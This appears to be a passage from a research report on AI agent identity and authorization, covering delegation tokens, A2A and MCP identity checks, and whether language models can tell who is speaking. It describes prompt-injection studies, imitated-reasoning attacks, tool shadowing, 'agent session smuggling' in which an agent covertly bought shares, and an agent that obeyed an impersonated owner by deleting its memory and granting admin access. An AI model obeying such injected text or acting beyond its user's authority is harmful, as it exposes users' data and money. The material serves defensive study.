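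A workload identity instead proves which piece of software is running. The best-known system is SPIFFE, which gives each running program a short-lived cryptographic identity and replaces it automatically. If the hotel agent had one, it would not need a fixed secret like the one ServiceNow's customers shared. But SPIFFE relies on control of the computers where the software runs, so South doubts that it can work between companies that cannot inspect each other's systems. SPIFFE also identifies only the program, so Kalyanasundaram recommends combining it with tokens that name the delegating user.

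The third remedy is to register each agent as a principal in its own right. Kalyanasundaram wants every agent to have a unique identity and an owner who is liable for what it does. An administrator could then suspend one agent without affecting its users, and retiring it would also remove the permissions it had passed on to others. Microsoft and Okta already sell identity systems for agents. South describes a draft that would extend SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across services, to cover agents. The commercial systems work together only to a limited extent, so one may not recognize an agent registered in another.

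These remedies are easy to combine because each establishes a different fact. In Maria's case, a workload identity could prove that the program calling the reservation service is the hotel agent. The token could show that the agent acts for Maria, and the registry could show which company is responsible for the agent.

### Do agents need new standards?

Kalyanasundaram argues that existing standards are enough for most purposes. OAuth already has one procedure for programs acting with a user's consent and another for programs acting on their own, and token exchange can narrow permissions at each hop. Developers know these tools, and twenty years of attacks have exposed many of their weaknesses. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise wrote in a post based on public comments that many of the challenges are the same ones that have troubled identity systems for decades. The ServiceNow case supports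 this view, because sharing one secret among all customers and relying on an unverified email address would have been serious mistakes in any web service, and fixing them required no new standard.

The argument for something new is that agents differ from earlier software. When a person clicks "Book", a program can record a clear instruction, but an agent has to work out what Maria wants from a sentence, a forwarded email or a photograph, and then decide how much authority that request gives it. South also describes an advertising agent that takes hundreds of actions within seconds after one instruction to reallocate a budget. Nobody could review each action, and people who face too many consent requests start approving them without reading. South suggests that people instead set limits in advance, such as a maximum budget, for the system to enforce.

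One such mechanism, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, already exists for purchases. The user signs a record of what she wants and then a second record that approves a particular basket. If she has authorized the purchase in advance, the agent can produce the second record itself, but only when the basket exactly meets her conditions. The signed records give the seller evidence of her intention that an ordinary access token does not contain. But a signed record can still misstate what she meant if the agent misunderstood her and she didn't notice.

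South and Kalyanasundaram both want to build on existing standards, and both see the largest gaps where agents cross company boundaries or delegate to other agents. Both have ties to the identity industry, South through partial funding from WorkOS and Kalyanasundaram through his or her employer, WSO2, which sells identity software. Their evidence for reusing existing standards is strongest within a single company, where one login service can set the rules for every agent. Between companies, token exchange works only if one company's authorization server accepts another's tokens, which the companies must arrange themselves because the standard doesn't specify how.

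NIST is starting with the easier setting, agents inside organisations. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to test existing standards such as OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM on these agents. The paper asked the public how to handle delegation and how to limit an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November 2026 NIST was still planning the project. The first phase leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it may not cover an agent like the one that books Maria's hotel.

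## How does one agent know which agent or tool it has reached?

A delegation token shows a hotel agent that Maria's assistant is calling on her behalf, but the token doesn't help the assistant check that it has reached the intended hotel agent. The assistant often starts with only a name from a list or a search result, and anyone can copy a name.

### Names, addresses, keys and companies

Suppose the assistant wants the booking agent of Northlight, an imaginary hotel company. Four different things could identify that agent:

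- its display name, "Northlight Booking"
- its network address, at northlight.example
- its cryptographic key, which it uses to sign messages
- the organisation legally responsible for its bookings, Northlight Ltd

Each can match what the assistant expects while another does not:

| What happened | Name | Address | Key | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger gives another agent the same name | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
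| Northlight lets its domain lapse and a stranger buys it | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| A thief copies the signing key and sets up a server elsewhere | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Northlight renames its agent "Aurora Stays" | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Northlight sells its hotel business, with the domain and the keys | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

If the assistant knows the right domain, checking the server's certificate protects it from the stranger with the copied name. That check stops protecting it if the domain lapses and someone else registers it, because the new owner can get a valid certificate. An assistant that had stored the old key would notice the new one, but it would also notice a new key whenever Northlight replaced its own for ordinary reasons. Maria's employer would have to learn of the sale of the business from a contract, a company register or Northlight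 itself, because no cryptographic check reveals it.

### Finding an agent in A2A

An A2A agent publishes its card at a fixed path on its own domain. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also lets clients get cards from registries or their own configuration. No single registry covers all A2A agents, and Anbiaee and colleagues point out that the protocol doesn't stop two agents from using the same name.

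If the card comes over HTTPS from northlight.example, the certificate shows that the assistant reached a server authorised for that domain, but if the card comes from a registry, the certificate identifies only the registry. AG2's *card signing*, a guide for users of the AG2 agent framework, explains that a signature travels with the card and remains valid after someone stores or forwards it. Without a signature, someone who altered the card could send the assistant's requests to another server or remove a login requirement.

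Version 1.0 of the A2A specification leaves much of this optional:

| Level | Rule |
|---|---|
| Must | Publish a card, encrypt connections in production, and never verify a card with an expired or revoked key |
| Should | Check the server's certificate, and verify at least one signature before trusting a card |
| May | Sign the card, and keep a store of trusted keys |

According to specification.website's *a2a agent cards*, the provider field, which names the organisation behind the agent, is also optional. A card can therefore be valid without naming any organisation.

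The rules on signatures can be read in two ways. If a client must always verify a signature before trusting a card, it cannot trust any unsigned card, even though the specification permits them. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article from the gateway company API7, says, less strictly, that clients should verify signatures when they are present. Under that reading, a missing signature is not a reason to distrust a card. A company that expects signed cards from Northlight should therefore record that expectation and reject any that are unsigned.

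### What a signed card proves

Northlight converts a card to a standard form before signing it, much as a SAML login service does with an assertion. It leaves out the signature field, puts the remaining fields in a fixed order and removes unnecessary spaces. The client repeats the conversion before checking the signature.

The conversion can go wrong because the A2A specification describes it inconsistently. The specification tells signers to keep required fields even when they are empty, and to keep optional fields explicitly set to their default value. But its step-by-step instructions for signing and verification mention only removing default values. A client built from those steps alone could delete `"streaming": false` from a card that Northlight had signed with that field included. The client would then reject a genuine card, which is inconvenient but safe.

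A valid signature shows only that the holder of some key approved this exact card. The agent may still lack the skills the card lists, and Northlight may no longer control the server at the listed address.

Someone other than the card's author must vouch for the key. The card's signature can include a web address for the public key. If the client accepts any such address, an impostor can supply both the card and the key that verifies it. The client therefore needs either an address it has reason to trust, such as one on a domain that Maria's employer has approved, or a key that the employer stored in advance. The API7 article adds that operators must decide which issuers and algorithms to accept and what to do when someone revokes a key or a card.

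A valid signature doesn't identify the signer if the secret key is public. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, part of a set of checks for websites that serve agents, warns about cards signed with example keys from internet standards. Those standards include the secret keys so that programmers can test their software, which means anyone could sign a card with them.

### Finding a tool in MCP

An MCP application usually finds servers through a configuration file, software installed on the same computer or an external registry. It connects to each server and requests its list of tools. Anbiaee and colleagues explain that clients identify servers by name and description, without cryptographic evidence of who provides them. A server whose name resembles that of a familiar server may therefore be mistaken for it.

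The official MCP registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, reduces this problem for public servers. It bases server names on GitHub accounts or domain names, and publishers must prove they control the account or domain before using the name. Northlight could register `example.northlight/booking`, its domain with the parts reversed, followed by the server's name. A stranger could not take that name but could still buy a similar domain and register a similar server name. The registry does not guarantee that a server is trustworthy, and applications can connect to unlisted servers.

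Tool names are less controlled than server names and need to be distinct only within one server, so a bank's payment server and a stranger's server can both offer a tool called `authorize_payment`. The application has a record of which connection each tool came from, but it can lose that information if it merges all the tools into one list and later looks them up by name alone.

### Four protocols compared

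The February 2026 study by Anbiaee and colleagues compared MCP and A2A with two less common protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). Agora lets agents negotiate how they will communicate, using shared documents that describe a format. ANP identifies agents with decentralised identifiers (DIDs), each linked to a public key.

The researchers rated the likelihood and impact of twelve possible weaknesses in each protocol from 1 to 3, then multiplied the two ratings. A product of 1 or 2 meant low risk, 3 or 4 medium, and 6 or 9 high. They based the ratings on expert judgement of the protocols' designs, not on counts of real incidents.

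| Protocol | How it establishes identity | Weakness the study identified |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Names and descriptions | No strict identity check |
| A2A | OAuth and signed tokens, plus a self-declared card | No global rule against duplicate names |
| Agora | Self-declared identities | Proof of identity is optional |
| ANP | DIDs | Supporting software may bypass the checks |

The study rated ANP highest on identity, A2A in the middle, and MCP and Agora lower. A2A's rating needs two qualifications. OAuth mostly identifies the caller to the hotel agent, so it does little to help Maria's assistant recognise the hotel agent. However, the study describes A2A's agent cards as unsigned, while version 1.0 allows signatures.

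### Tools run from the wrong provider

Anbiaee and colleagues also tested one of MCP's weaknesses by connecting a client to two servers that offered a payment tool with the same name. One server represented a payment company approved by a bank, and the other belonged to an attacker and returned convincing approvals. The attacker could not break into the client's computer, intercept its traffic or defeat any cryptography.

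The client repeated the same payment task 100 times under each of seven conditions. The researchers counted an attempt as a failure if the client ran the attacker's tool while the genuine one was available.

| How the client chose a tool | Condition | Failures in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| First match in its configuration | Genuine server listed first | 0 |
| First match in its configuration | Attacker's server listed first | 100 |
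| First match in a registry folder | File names put the genuine server first | 0 |
| First match in a registry folder | File names put the attacker's server first | 100 |
| Best match with the task | Genuine tool had the more trustworthy description | 0 |
| Best match with the task | Attacker's tool had the more trustworthy description | 100 |
| Best match, with ties broken at random | Both descriptions identical | 52 |

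The 100% failure rate therefore applies to three of the seven conditions, and three others had no failures at all. In those six, the client followed a fixed rule and the inputs did not change, so one trial would have shown as much as a hundred. The 52 failures in the seventh condition are about what a coin toss would produce. The experiment shows what certain selection rules do when names collide, but it does not measure how often a real MCP application runs the wrong tool.

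The set-up also leaves out much of a real agent system. The researchers describe a scoring rule that behaves like an agent, but they don't mention a language model choosing the tools. Nobody had to approve the payment. The attacker's server was already connected, so the experiment doesn't measure how hard it would be to persuade a user to install one. Both servers communicated with the client through local program connections, so the test didn't involve web addresses, certificates or OAuth.

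Still, the experiment reveals a real design problem. The user asked for the "official bank-approved verified" tool, and the client compared the task with descriptions that the servers had written about themselves. An attacker can write those words as easily as a bank can. An application can prevent the collision by storing a server identifier with every tool and using both in each call. This keeps a call meant for one connection from going to another, but someone must still establish that the chosen server belongs to the payment company. Anbiaee and colleagues propose tying each tool's identity to its provider with certificates or signatures, but leave the design for later work.

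### The Ariel University study

In July 2026, news reports described 33 flaws in systems that let AI agents buy and sell. The reports were based on *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026), a paper from Ariel University in Israel. The paper examined CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents; Fetch.ai's uAgents framework; and the sample code for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2).

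The total consists of 11 findings in CoralOS, 8 in uAgents and 14 in AP2. One of the CoralOS findings is a combination of three others. Many of the flaws have nothing to do with mistaken identity. For example, nine are race conditions, in which the timing of two operations can defeat a check such as a spending limit. The main missing identity checks were these:

| Project | What the software accepted | What it did not check |
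|---|---|---|
| CoralOS | Descriptions of agents from a marketplace | A signature on the description |
| CoralOS | A payment address from another server | Whether the address belonged to the intended party |
| CoralOS | Requests to receive another group's events | Whether the agent had permission |
| uAgents | An agent's network address from a directory | Whether the address belonged to that agent |
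| AP2 | Calls to a merchant's payment tools | Who was calling |
| AP2 | Requests for payment credentials | Who was calling |
| AP2 | A user's email address in a message | Whether the calling agent could act for that user |

The AP2 email flaw resembles the ServiceNow case, in which a program accepted an email address as proof of whom it was serving. Louck attributes the AP2 flaw to the specification itself. The two missing caller checks affect only the Python sample, because the Go version performs them. Louck's *aip bench* (2026), the dataset that accompanies the paper, recommends binding the email address to the agent's verified identity at the start of a session.

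Louck reports a 100% success rate for attacks run against live systems. Live tests support most of the CoralOS findings and one uAgents finding, while the AP2 findings rest mainly on reading the code. In the one live AP2 test, the merchant's software responded to a caller without credentials with an error about a missing purchase approval instead of a demand to log in. The test therefore demonstrated the missing login check but not a theft.

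The payment-address test also stopped early because a limit on free test currency prevented the final transfer, but by then CoralOS had accepted a false address from a server that Louck controlled. Sellers normally name their own payment addresses, which causes harm when the buyer has reached the wrong seller or someone has compromised the right one. CoralOS could check the address against a verified identity, but the buyer must first know which identity to expect.

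Louck pointed the real uAgents software at a false directory. To do the same, an outside attacker would have to control the directory's domain name, redirect its internet traffic or change the victim's settings. This is harder than publishing an agent with a misleading name, but a successful attacker could redirect messages meant for many agents.

Louck notified all three projects on 6 July 2026 and allowed 90 days before publishing full details. By 27 July, Google's reward programme for open-source flaws had declined the AP2 reports, citing the project's lower tier in the programme. It is unclear from that decision alone whether Google disputed the flaws. CoralOS and Fetch.ai had not yet responded substantively. Ten of the eleven CoralOS findings remained in version 1.4.0, which fixed only a race condition in a spending limit.

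CoralOS had already fixed a related fault in version 1.1.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-30968* (2026) describes a connection point that did not properly check that an agent belonged to the session it was joining. CoralOS's *The Security Dichotomy in Agent Communication Protocols* also welcomed adversarial testing in a comment on *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025), an earlier study by Louck and two colleagues. That comment predates the July findings.

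### Which identifier should an agent use?

Proposals for agent identity mostly build on domain names, DIDs or signed web requests. They differ in who can create an identity and what happens when its owner loses control of it:

| | Domain name with certificate | DID | Signed bot request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it? | A registrar provides the domain, and a certificate authority checks control of it | Depends on the type, but often the owner creates it | The bot's operator creates a key and publishes it on its own domain |
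| Who can revoke it? | The certificate authority can revoke the certificate, and the registrar can suspend the domain | Usually the owner, if the type allows it | The operator can remove the key, and a website can block the bot |
| How does the owner recover it? | Regains the domain if necessary, then gets a new certificate | Depends on the type, and may be impossible | Regains the domain if necessary, then publishes a new key |
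| Does it stop look-alike names? | No | No | No |

A certificate for northlight.example normally proves that its holder controls that domain. Some certificates also name a company that the certificate authority has checked, which comes closer to identifying the legally responsible organisation. But a stranger who registers northlight-hotels.example can get a valid certificate for it. An assistant will detect the difference if it compares complete domain names with an approved list, but may miss it if it searches for "Northlight" and accepts the closest result.

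DIDs differ in whether their keys can be replaced. A did:key identifier is derived from a public key. Anyone can create one without permission, but nobody can revoke it or attach a new key if the old one is lost. With did:web, the owner publishes a document on a domain and can update the keys in it. This makes recovery easier, but whoever takes over the domain can also take over the identity.

Louck built a did:web check into PCAT, a defensive program that sits between agents and the services they use:

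1. It fetches the DID document from the owner's domain.
2. It uses the key in the document to verify the caller's proof of identity.
3. It checks that the document has not marked the identity as revoked.
4. It checks that the identity may use the payment address in the request.

In a test, the program blocked all six bad cases, including one with a revoked identity and one with a replaced key, and accepted the authorised payment address. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, and Louck wrote both it and the defence. If an operator has not set up a service to look up DIDs, the program records the request and lets it through.

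Anbiaee and colleagues rate ANP as having almost no risk from naming collisions because every DID is unique. But they also warn that a malicious agent could pose as a reputable one, because agents in ANP describe their own abilities. If a search shows two agents called "Northlight Booking", an assistant can use their DIDs to tell them apart, but it can identify the company's agent this way only if it already knows which DID belongs to the company.

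Signed bot requests mainly work in the opposite direction, letting a website recognise the program that calls it. In Web Bot Auth, the operator publishes a public key at a fixed place on its domain, and the bot signs selected parts of each request. The site looks up the key and verifies the signature. Northlight could use this to recognise Maria's assistant, but the assistant would still need a certificate or another method to recognise Northlight. The signature also doesn't show whether Maria authorised the request, which is what a delegation token is for.

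Recovery is particularly important when an identity controls money. Louck found that uAgents generated two wallet keys the first time it ran, used one and saved the other. After a restart, the agent had a different wallet address and could no longer access money sent to the first. No authority could recreate the lost key, whereas a company that loses a website certificate can get a new one by proving again that it controls its domain.

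Signatures made with a stolen key remain valid until clients stop trusting the key. Louck suggests requiring signatures from both the publisher and the registry, or recording signed entries in a public log. A thief would then need more than one key, or would leave a record that the owner could notice.

These identifiers work best for agents that last long enough to have a domain or a stored key. But an assistant may create a temporary agent for one search and shut it down minutes later. The IETF draft *A2A Trust* (2026) argues that no current standard lets a service verify that another agent legitimately created the temporary one, or that the temporary agent has no more permissions than it should. The draft proposes extending the certificate system to cover temporary agents.

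## Can a language model tell who is speaking to it?

A certificate or signature can confirm that Maria's assistant has reached Northlight's booking agent. But ordinary software makes that check, and the language model that chooses the assistant's next step receives only text. The model has to infer whether each passage came from Maria, Northlight's agent or a stranger who posted it on a web page. Current models do this unreliably, responding to a passage's style, wording and position as well as to the labels that the application adds.

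### One sequence of tokens

A language model processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each time an application calls the model, it joins the messages so far into one sequence and inserts role tags to mark their sources. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to book the hotel that a colleague recommended by email. The sequence then contains:

1. a system tag, followed by the operator's instructions and descriptions of the tools
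2. a user tag, followed by Maria's request
3. a tag for the model's own output, followed by its call to the email tool
4. a tool tag, followed by the text of the colleague's email

Many models have another tag for their private reasoning. As Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, the tags also signal authority. System instructions outrank the user's, and the model should use tool output as information but never follow it as instructions. If the email contains a line asking for a scan of Maria's passport, the model should treat that line as part of the email. Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to obey such text.

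The application fetched the email itself, so it doesn't have to infer where the text came from. It can store the text in a separate variable with the name of the tool that returned it. The model receives only a few tokens indicating that source, and it has learned from examples how those tokens should affect its response.

### Is this a parser differential?

If the application records the passport request as email text but the model follows it as an instruction from Maria, the mismatch fits the definition of a parser differential, and the result is identity confusion.

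The comparison with SAML or HTTP is limited. Those formats have grammars, so engineers can usually determine which program misread a message and fix that program. Role tags also have a grammar, so software can find exactly where a tool message begins and ends. But no grammar determines whether a sentence inside that message is an instruction the model should follow. The model's developer can write a rule about this, but training only makes the model more likely to follow it.

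A model can give a passage the wrong authority even when every tag is in the right place. "Identity confusion" describes this failure better than "parser differential", and correcting a parser can't fix it. A filter that screens text for a model can also interpret that text differently than the model does.

### Role tags and writing style

Ye and colleagues studied how models represent the source of a text internally. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, processed by OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, and looked at the passages in which the model had reasoned privately:

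| Tags on the conversation | Average probability the probe gave to "model's reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

The probes still identified the reasoning as reasoning when its tag was missing or wrong. A similar pattern appeared in 200 real conversations across four open models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Even when user-written text was placed inside tool tags, the probes gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that it came from a user.

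Ye and colleagues also tested whether this confusion changes what models do. They asked agents running on six OpenAI models, including three from the GPT-5 family, to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to upload a secret file. Ordinary injected commands succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts, except on gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded in 26%. Adding text that imitated the model's own reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. In a separate test with harmful chat requests, rewriting the imitated reasoning in a different style while keeping its argument reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%.

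The rewriting test is good evidence that style influences these models. The probes also predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% for the injected commands that the probes rated least like user text to 70% for those they rated most like it. However, the probes covered only four open models of moderate size, so they do not show directly what happens inside GPT-5. The researchers conclude that models resist injection by memorising known attacks rather than by perceiving roles correctly. That goes further than their measurements, which leave open the possibility that tags have some effect.

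### Role, position and label

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, found that role tags affect some models. They gave 14 open-weight models harmless, conflicting instructions, such as different ways of capitalising a field name, and scored almost 1.9 million replies. They kept the wording fixed and changed each instruction's position, its role tag and whether a text label named its source.

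The two gpt-oss models followed an operator's policy at the end of the input in about 88% of decided conflicts when it had the developer tag, which ranks above the user tag. They followed the same policy in only 54% to 63% of decided conflicts when it arrived in a user message with a label attributing it to the operator. So the tag affected the same two models in which Ye and colleagues found that style dominated.

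Qwen models relied much more on order. In the main comparison, the operator's policy came first and conflicted with later instructions. Among replies that followed one or the other, Qwen 3 models followed the policy 6% to 17% of the time, Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%, and the two gpt-oss models 63% and 76%. When Laddha and colleagues also counted usable replies that followed neither, the smaller gpt-oss model followed the policy only 35% of the time.

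Models followed the first of two conflicting instructions 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. An application developer could therefore change which instruction a model follows by joining two messages.

In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, a policy at the start of the input was 6 to 49 percentage points less effective in the real system message than in a labelled user message, depending on the model. The cause is uncertain because the chat formats put tool descriptions in the same message as the policy, so moving the policy also changed its position relative to them. At most 2.92% of replies mentioned or hedged any of these conflicts, so users would rarely notice them.

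Some failures may not involve mistaken identity. In experiments reported in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), models carried out a casual request as readily as one with forged authority. Better recognition of speakers would not help much if a model follows instructions in any text. The revised paper withdraws wording that implied models correctly judged a request to be unauthorised and then acted on it. In a new run of 6,000 trials, models showed doubt about the request in only 25 of 509 cases where they complied after being told to reflect.

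### What hierarchy training has achieved

In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes this as training models to follow compatible instructions from a lower rank and ignore conflicting ones. If an operator tells the assistant to discuss only travel, a user's request for an answer in French is compatible with that rule, so the model should follow both. A request for tax advice conflicts with the rule, so the model should ignore it.

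Later training used harder conflicts. *IH-Challenge* (2026) used an attacking model to generate new conflicting instructions during training, and programs to grade the responses. It ranks instructions by source, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and tool. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only as far as the higher-ranking ones allow.

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, measured the results in 32 model configurations, using 2,323 scenarios with conflicts. Some tested whether a model kept to the system's rules when a user asked it to break them, and others whether it ignored instructions inside tool output. The selected scores show how much models differ:

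| Model | Followed system over user | Followed user over tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| GPT 5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The best models have improved much more than the average suggests. Claude Opus 4.6 ignored every injected instruction in five runs of the tool-output scenarios. In general, models were better at protecting information (80.3%) than at keeping the format of their answers (49.8%), so an average may not show which kind of instruction succeeds. The benchmark appeared in July 2026 and does not cover models released since.

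A perfect score on a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how a model will respond to someone who keeps trying new ones. Ye and colleagues cite 2025 research in which human testers reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. That research predates several of the models in the table, so it doesn't show how well those models would resist the same testing.

Operators can improve compliance somewhat by warning the model about tool output. McCauley and colleagues found that a detailed warning raised average compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%, though it had almost no effect on Qwen 3 235B. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which stating the hierarchy in the prompt helped little.

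The usual hierarchy also has no separate rank for other agents. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that current methods rely on a few role labels fixed during training, while an agent receives text from many sources that deserve different levels of trust. An application may have to label a message from Northlight's agent as tool output or as a user message, though neither describes it well.

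### Do agents obey other agents more readily?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025 by trying to make them run malware through three routes:

| Source of the command | Models that ran it at least once |
|---|---|
| The user's own prompt | 17 of 18 |
| A document the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 |
| Another agent, which had read such a document | 18 of 18 |

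The researchers conclude that models apply weaker safeguards to requests from other agents. But the evidence is limited because only three models had resisted either of the other routes: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. The researchers counted a model as vulnerable if even one of up to 18 attempts succeeded.

The tests also changed more than the speaker. The agent that received the command from another agent had only one job, to execute instructions and return the output, and it received the command without the persuasive text used in the other tests. Lupinacci and colleagues show that passing a command through a second agent can defeat a refusal, but not that models trust agents more than people. Testing that would require sending the same command to the same agent and changing only the stated sender.

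*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) examined 1,488 exchanges in which one agent asked for help from another that held sensitive information. Risk was greater when trust between the agents was higher. The researchers set the level of trust, so the result supports limiting trust but does not show how much agents trust each other by default.

A malicious agent can also influence another over a whole conversation. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls its version of this attack "agent session smuggling". In its demonstrations, a user asked a financial assistant for market news, and the assistant passed the request over A2A to a research agent that the attackers controlled. Before returning the news, the research agent sent extra messages:

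- In one demonstration, it asked apparently harmless follow-up questions until the financial assistant revealed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation.
- In the other, it added requirements that led the financial assistant to buy ten shares without the user's knowledge.

Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A and had not seen the attack used outside its tests. The protocol delivered the messages correctly, and the financial assistant could have identified exactly which agent sent them. The assistant failed because it let an agent it used for news direct its other tools. Unit 42 recommends signed agent cards to prevent impersonation, but notes that they don't stop a trusted agent from turning malicious. It mainly recommends requiring the user's approval for sensitive actions through a part of the application that the model cannot influence. In the share-buying case, the user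 would then have seen a request to approve a trade.

### False claims to be the owner

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let twenty researchers interact with a group of agents for two weeks. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and command-line access, and they talked to people on Discord. Each agent had an owner with authority over it.

One researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of agent Ash's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash detected that the account's permanent user ID had not changed and refused the request. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation there, so it accepted the claim. It deleted its memory and instruction files and gave the researcher administrative access.

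In a later test, a researcher used the same impersonation to report a fake emergency to Ash, accusing a named person of planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts.

Discord provided a reliable identifier in both channels, but in the new one Ash relied on the display name and the tone of the conversation. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. It would be safer for the application to compare the IDs itself and refuse administrative requests from any account but the owner's, however convincing the message. This would not help if someone had taken over the owner's account.

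Agents in the same study resisted other false claims. One refused more than 14 variations of a request that used fake authority tags, and replied that such tags "don't grant authority". Two others, Doug and Mira, rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts.

They reached the right result in that case, but their reasoning was weaker. They checked the email's warning by asking Andy's Discord account, one of the accounts the email said an impostor controlled. If the warning had been true, the impostor could have given the same reassuring answer.

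Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The study can't show which model better recognises its owner, because the agents faced different attacks and the researchers did not measure success rates. Several people tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded.

### A public agent with a collaborator's account

In August 2026, the security company Pillar Security disclosed that one AI agent could trigger a more privileged one in a public Google code repository. The repository holds the Python version of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), which developers use to build agents. According to *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a public agent there read and commented on code changes submitted by anyone, while more privileged agents responded only to comments from project members and other trusted accounts.

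The public agent posted its comments through an account called adk-bot, which had the rights of a collaborator on the project. That made the following attack possible:

1. An outsider submitted a code change with instructions for the public agent hidden in its description.
2. The public agent followed them and posted a comment addressed to a privileged agent.
3. The repository's automation saw that a collaborator had posted the comment and started the privileged agent.

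The automation identified the account correctly but could not detect that an outsider had used the public agent as a confused deputy to control the comment's content.

Lisichkin tested this attack in a copy of the setup. An attacker with the privileged agent's credentials could edit other people's comments and create a convincing false record that a code change had passed review. A maintainer would still have had to merge the change.

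Pillar reported the problem to Google on 2 June 2026, and Google accepted the report the next day. In July, Google's reward panel decided that the problem's impact "does not meet the bar for a financial reward", because an attacker would still have to deceive a maintainer. Google credited Pillar with the discovery and made the repository more secure.

Days after the first report, Lisichkin found a similar weakness in newly added agents. One agent analysed problem reports from the public, and its comments could start a second agent that wrote fixes. The second agent ran on a machine that held adk-bot's access token and a Google Cloud key, and a flaw in the agent's command restrictions could have exposed both. Google removed these workflows by 2 July and confirmed the fix on 21 July. It judged the impact lower than Pillar had suggested, because code had to pass an internal import and review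 before it reached Google's codebase, and because the cloud key belonged to a project used only for managing GitHub. Google had not made a final reward decision on this second finding when Pillar published its report.

Lisichkin calls the case the first practical example of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The vulnerable agents were in production, but neither Pillar's report nor OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026) describes a criminal attack using the flaw. Other people had already tried to inject instructions into the project's agents, and one researcher had made the public agent repeat a test phrase.

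The project could have prevented the escalation without improving either model. Lisichkin advises giving each agent its own account with narrow permissions and letting an agent start a more privileged one only if the request passes a check that injected text cannot satisfy. The automation could have refused to start a privileged agent in response to any comment from adk-bot.

### Marking data inside the model

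After hierarchy training, a model must still infer authority from tokens. Another approach gives it the source of each passage as a separate signal. Instructional Segment Embedding adds learned information about the role to every token's numerical representation, which marks the role throughout the text instead of only at its start.

*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes a model architecture built around this idea. The application gives the model the source of each passage as a separate signal, which the model uses while it generates a response. An attacker who controls the text of an email can imitate Maria's style but cannot change this signal. The model still has to learn to act on the signal correctly, and a company that uses someone else's model cannot add the feature itself.

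### Tracking sources outside the model

Ordinary software can keep a record of where data came from and use it to limit what the model can do. The best-known design is CaMeL, published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the procedure, which in Maria's case could work like this:

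1. A planning model sees Maria's request but not the email. It writes a short program to find the email, extract the name of the hotel and book a room there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the email to a second model that has no access to tools.
3. The second model returns the hotel's name, and the interpreter stores it with a tag recording that it came from the email.
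4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy might allow an email to supply the name of a hotel but not the account that receives the payment.

A line in the email requesting Maria's passport cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it. The email could still supply the wrong hotel's name, so the policy checks are necessary. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) makes the general point that data can cause harm through what it influences, even if its content looks harmless. FIDES, a related system, labels data by how trustworthy and confidential it is, and enforces those labels while the agent runs.

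These designs offer stronger protection than role training because the interpreter does not depend on either model recognising an attack. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that the protection covers only the information flows that the interpreter tracks. Suppose a program changes a value only if an email contains a certain word. An unchanged value then reveals that the word is missing, but CaMeL may not tag it. Developers also relax some rules to keep their systems usable, and reviewers then have to check whether each exception is safe.

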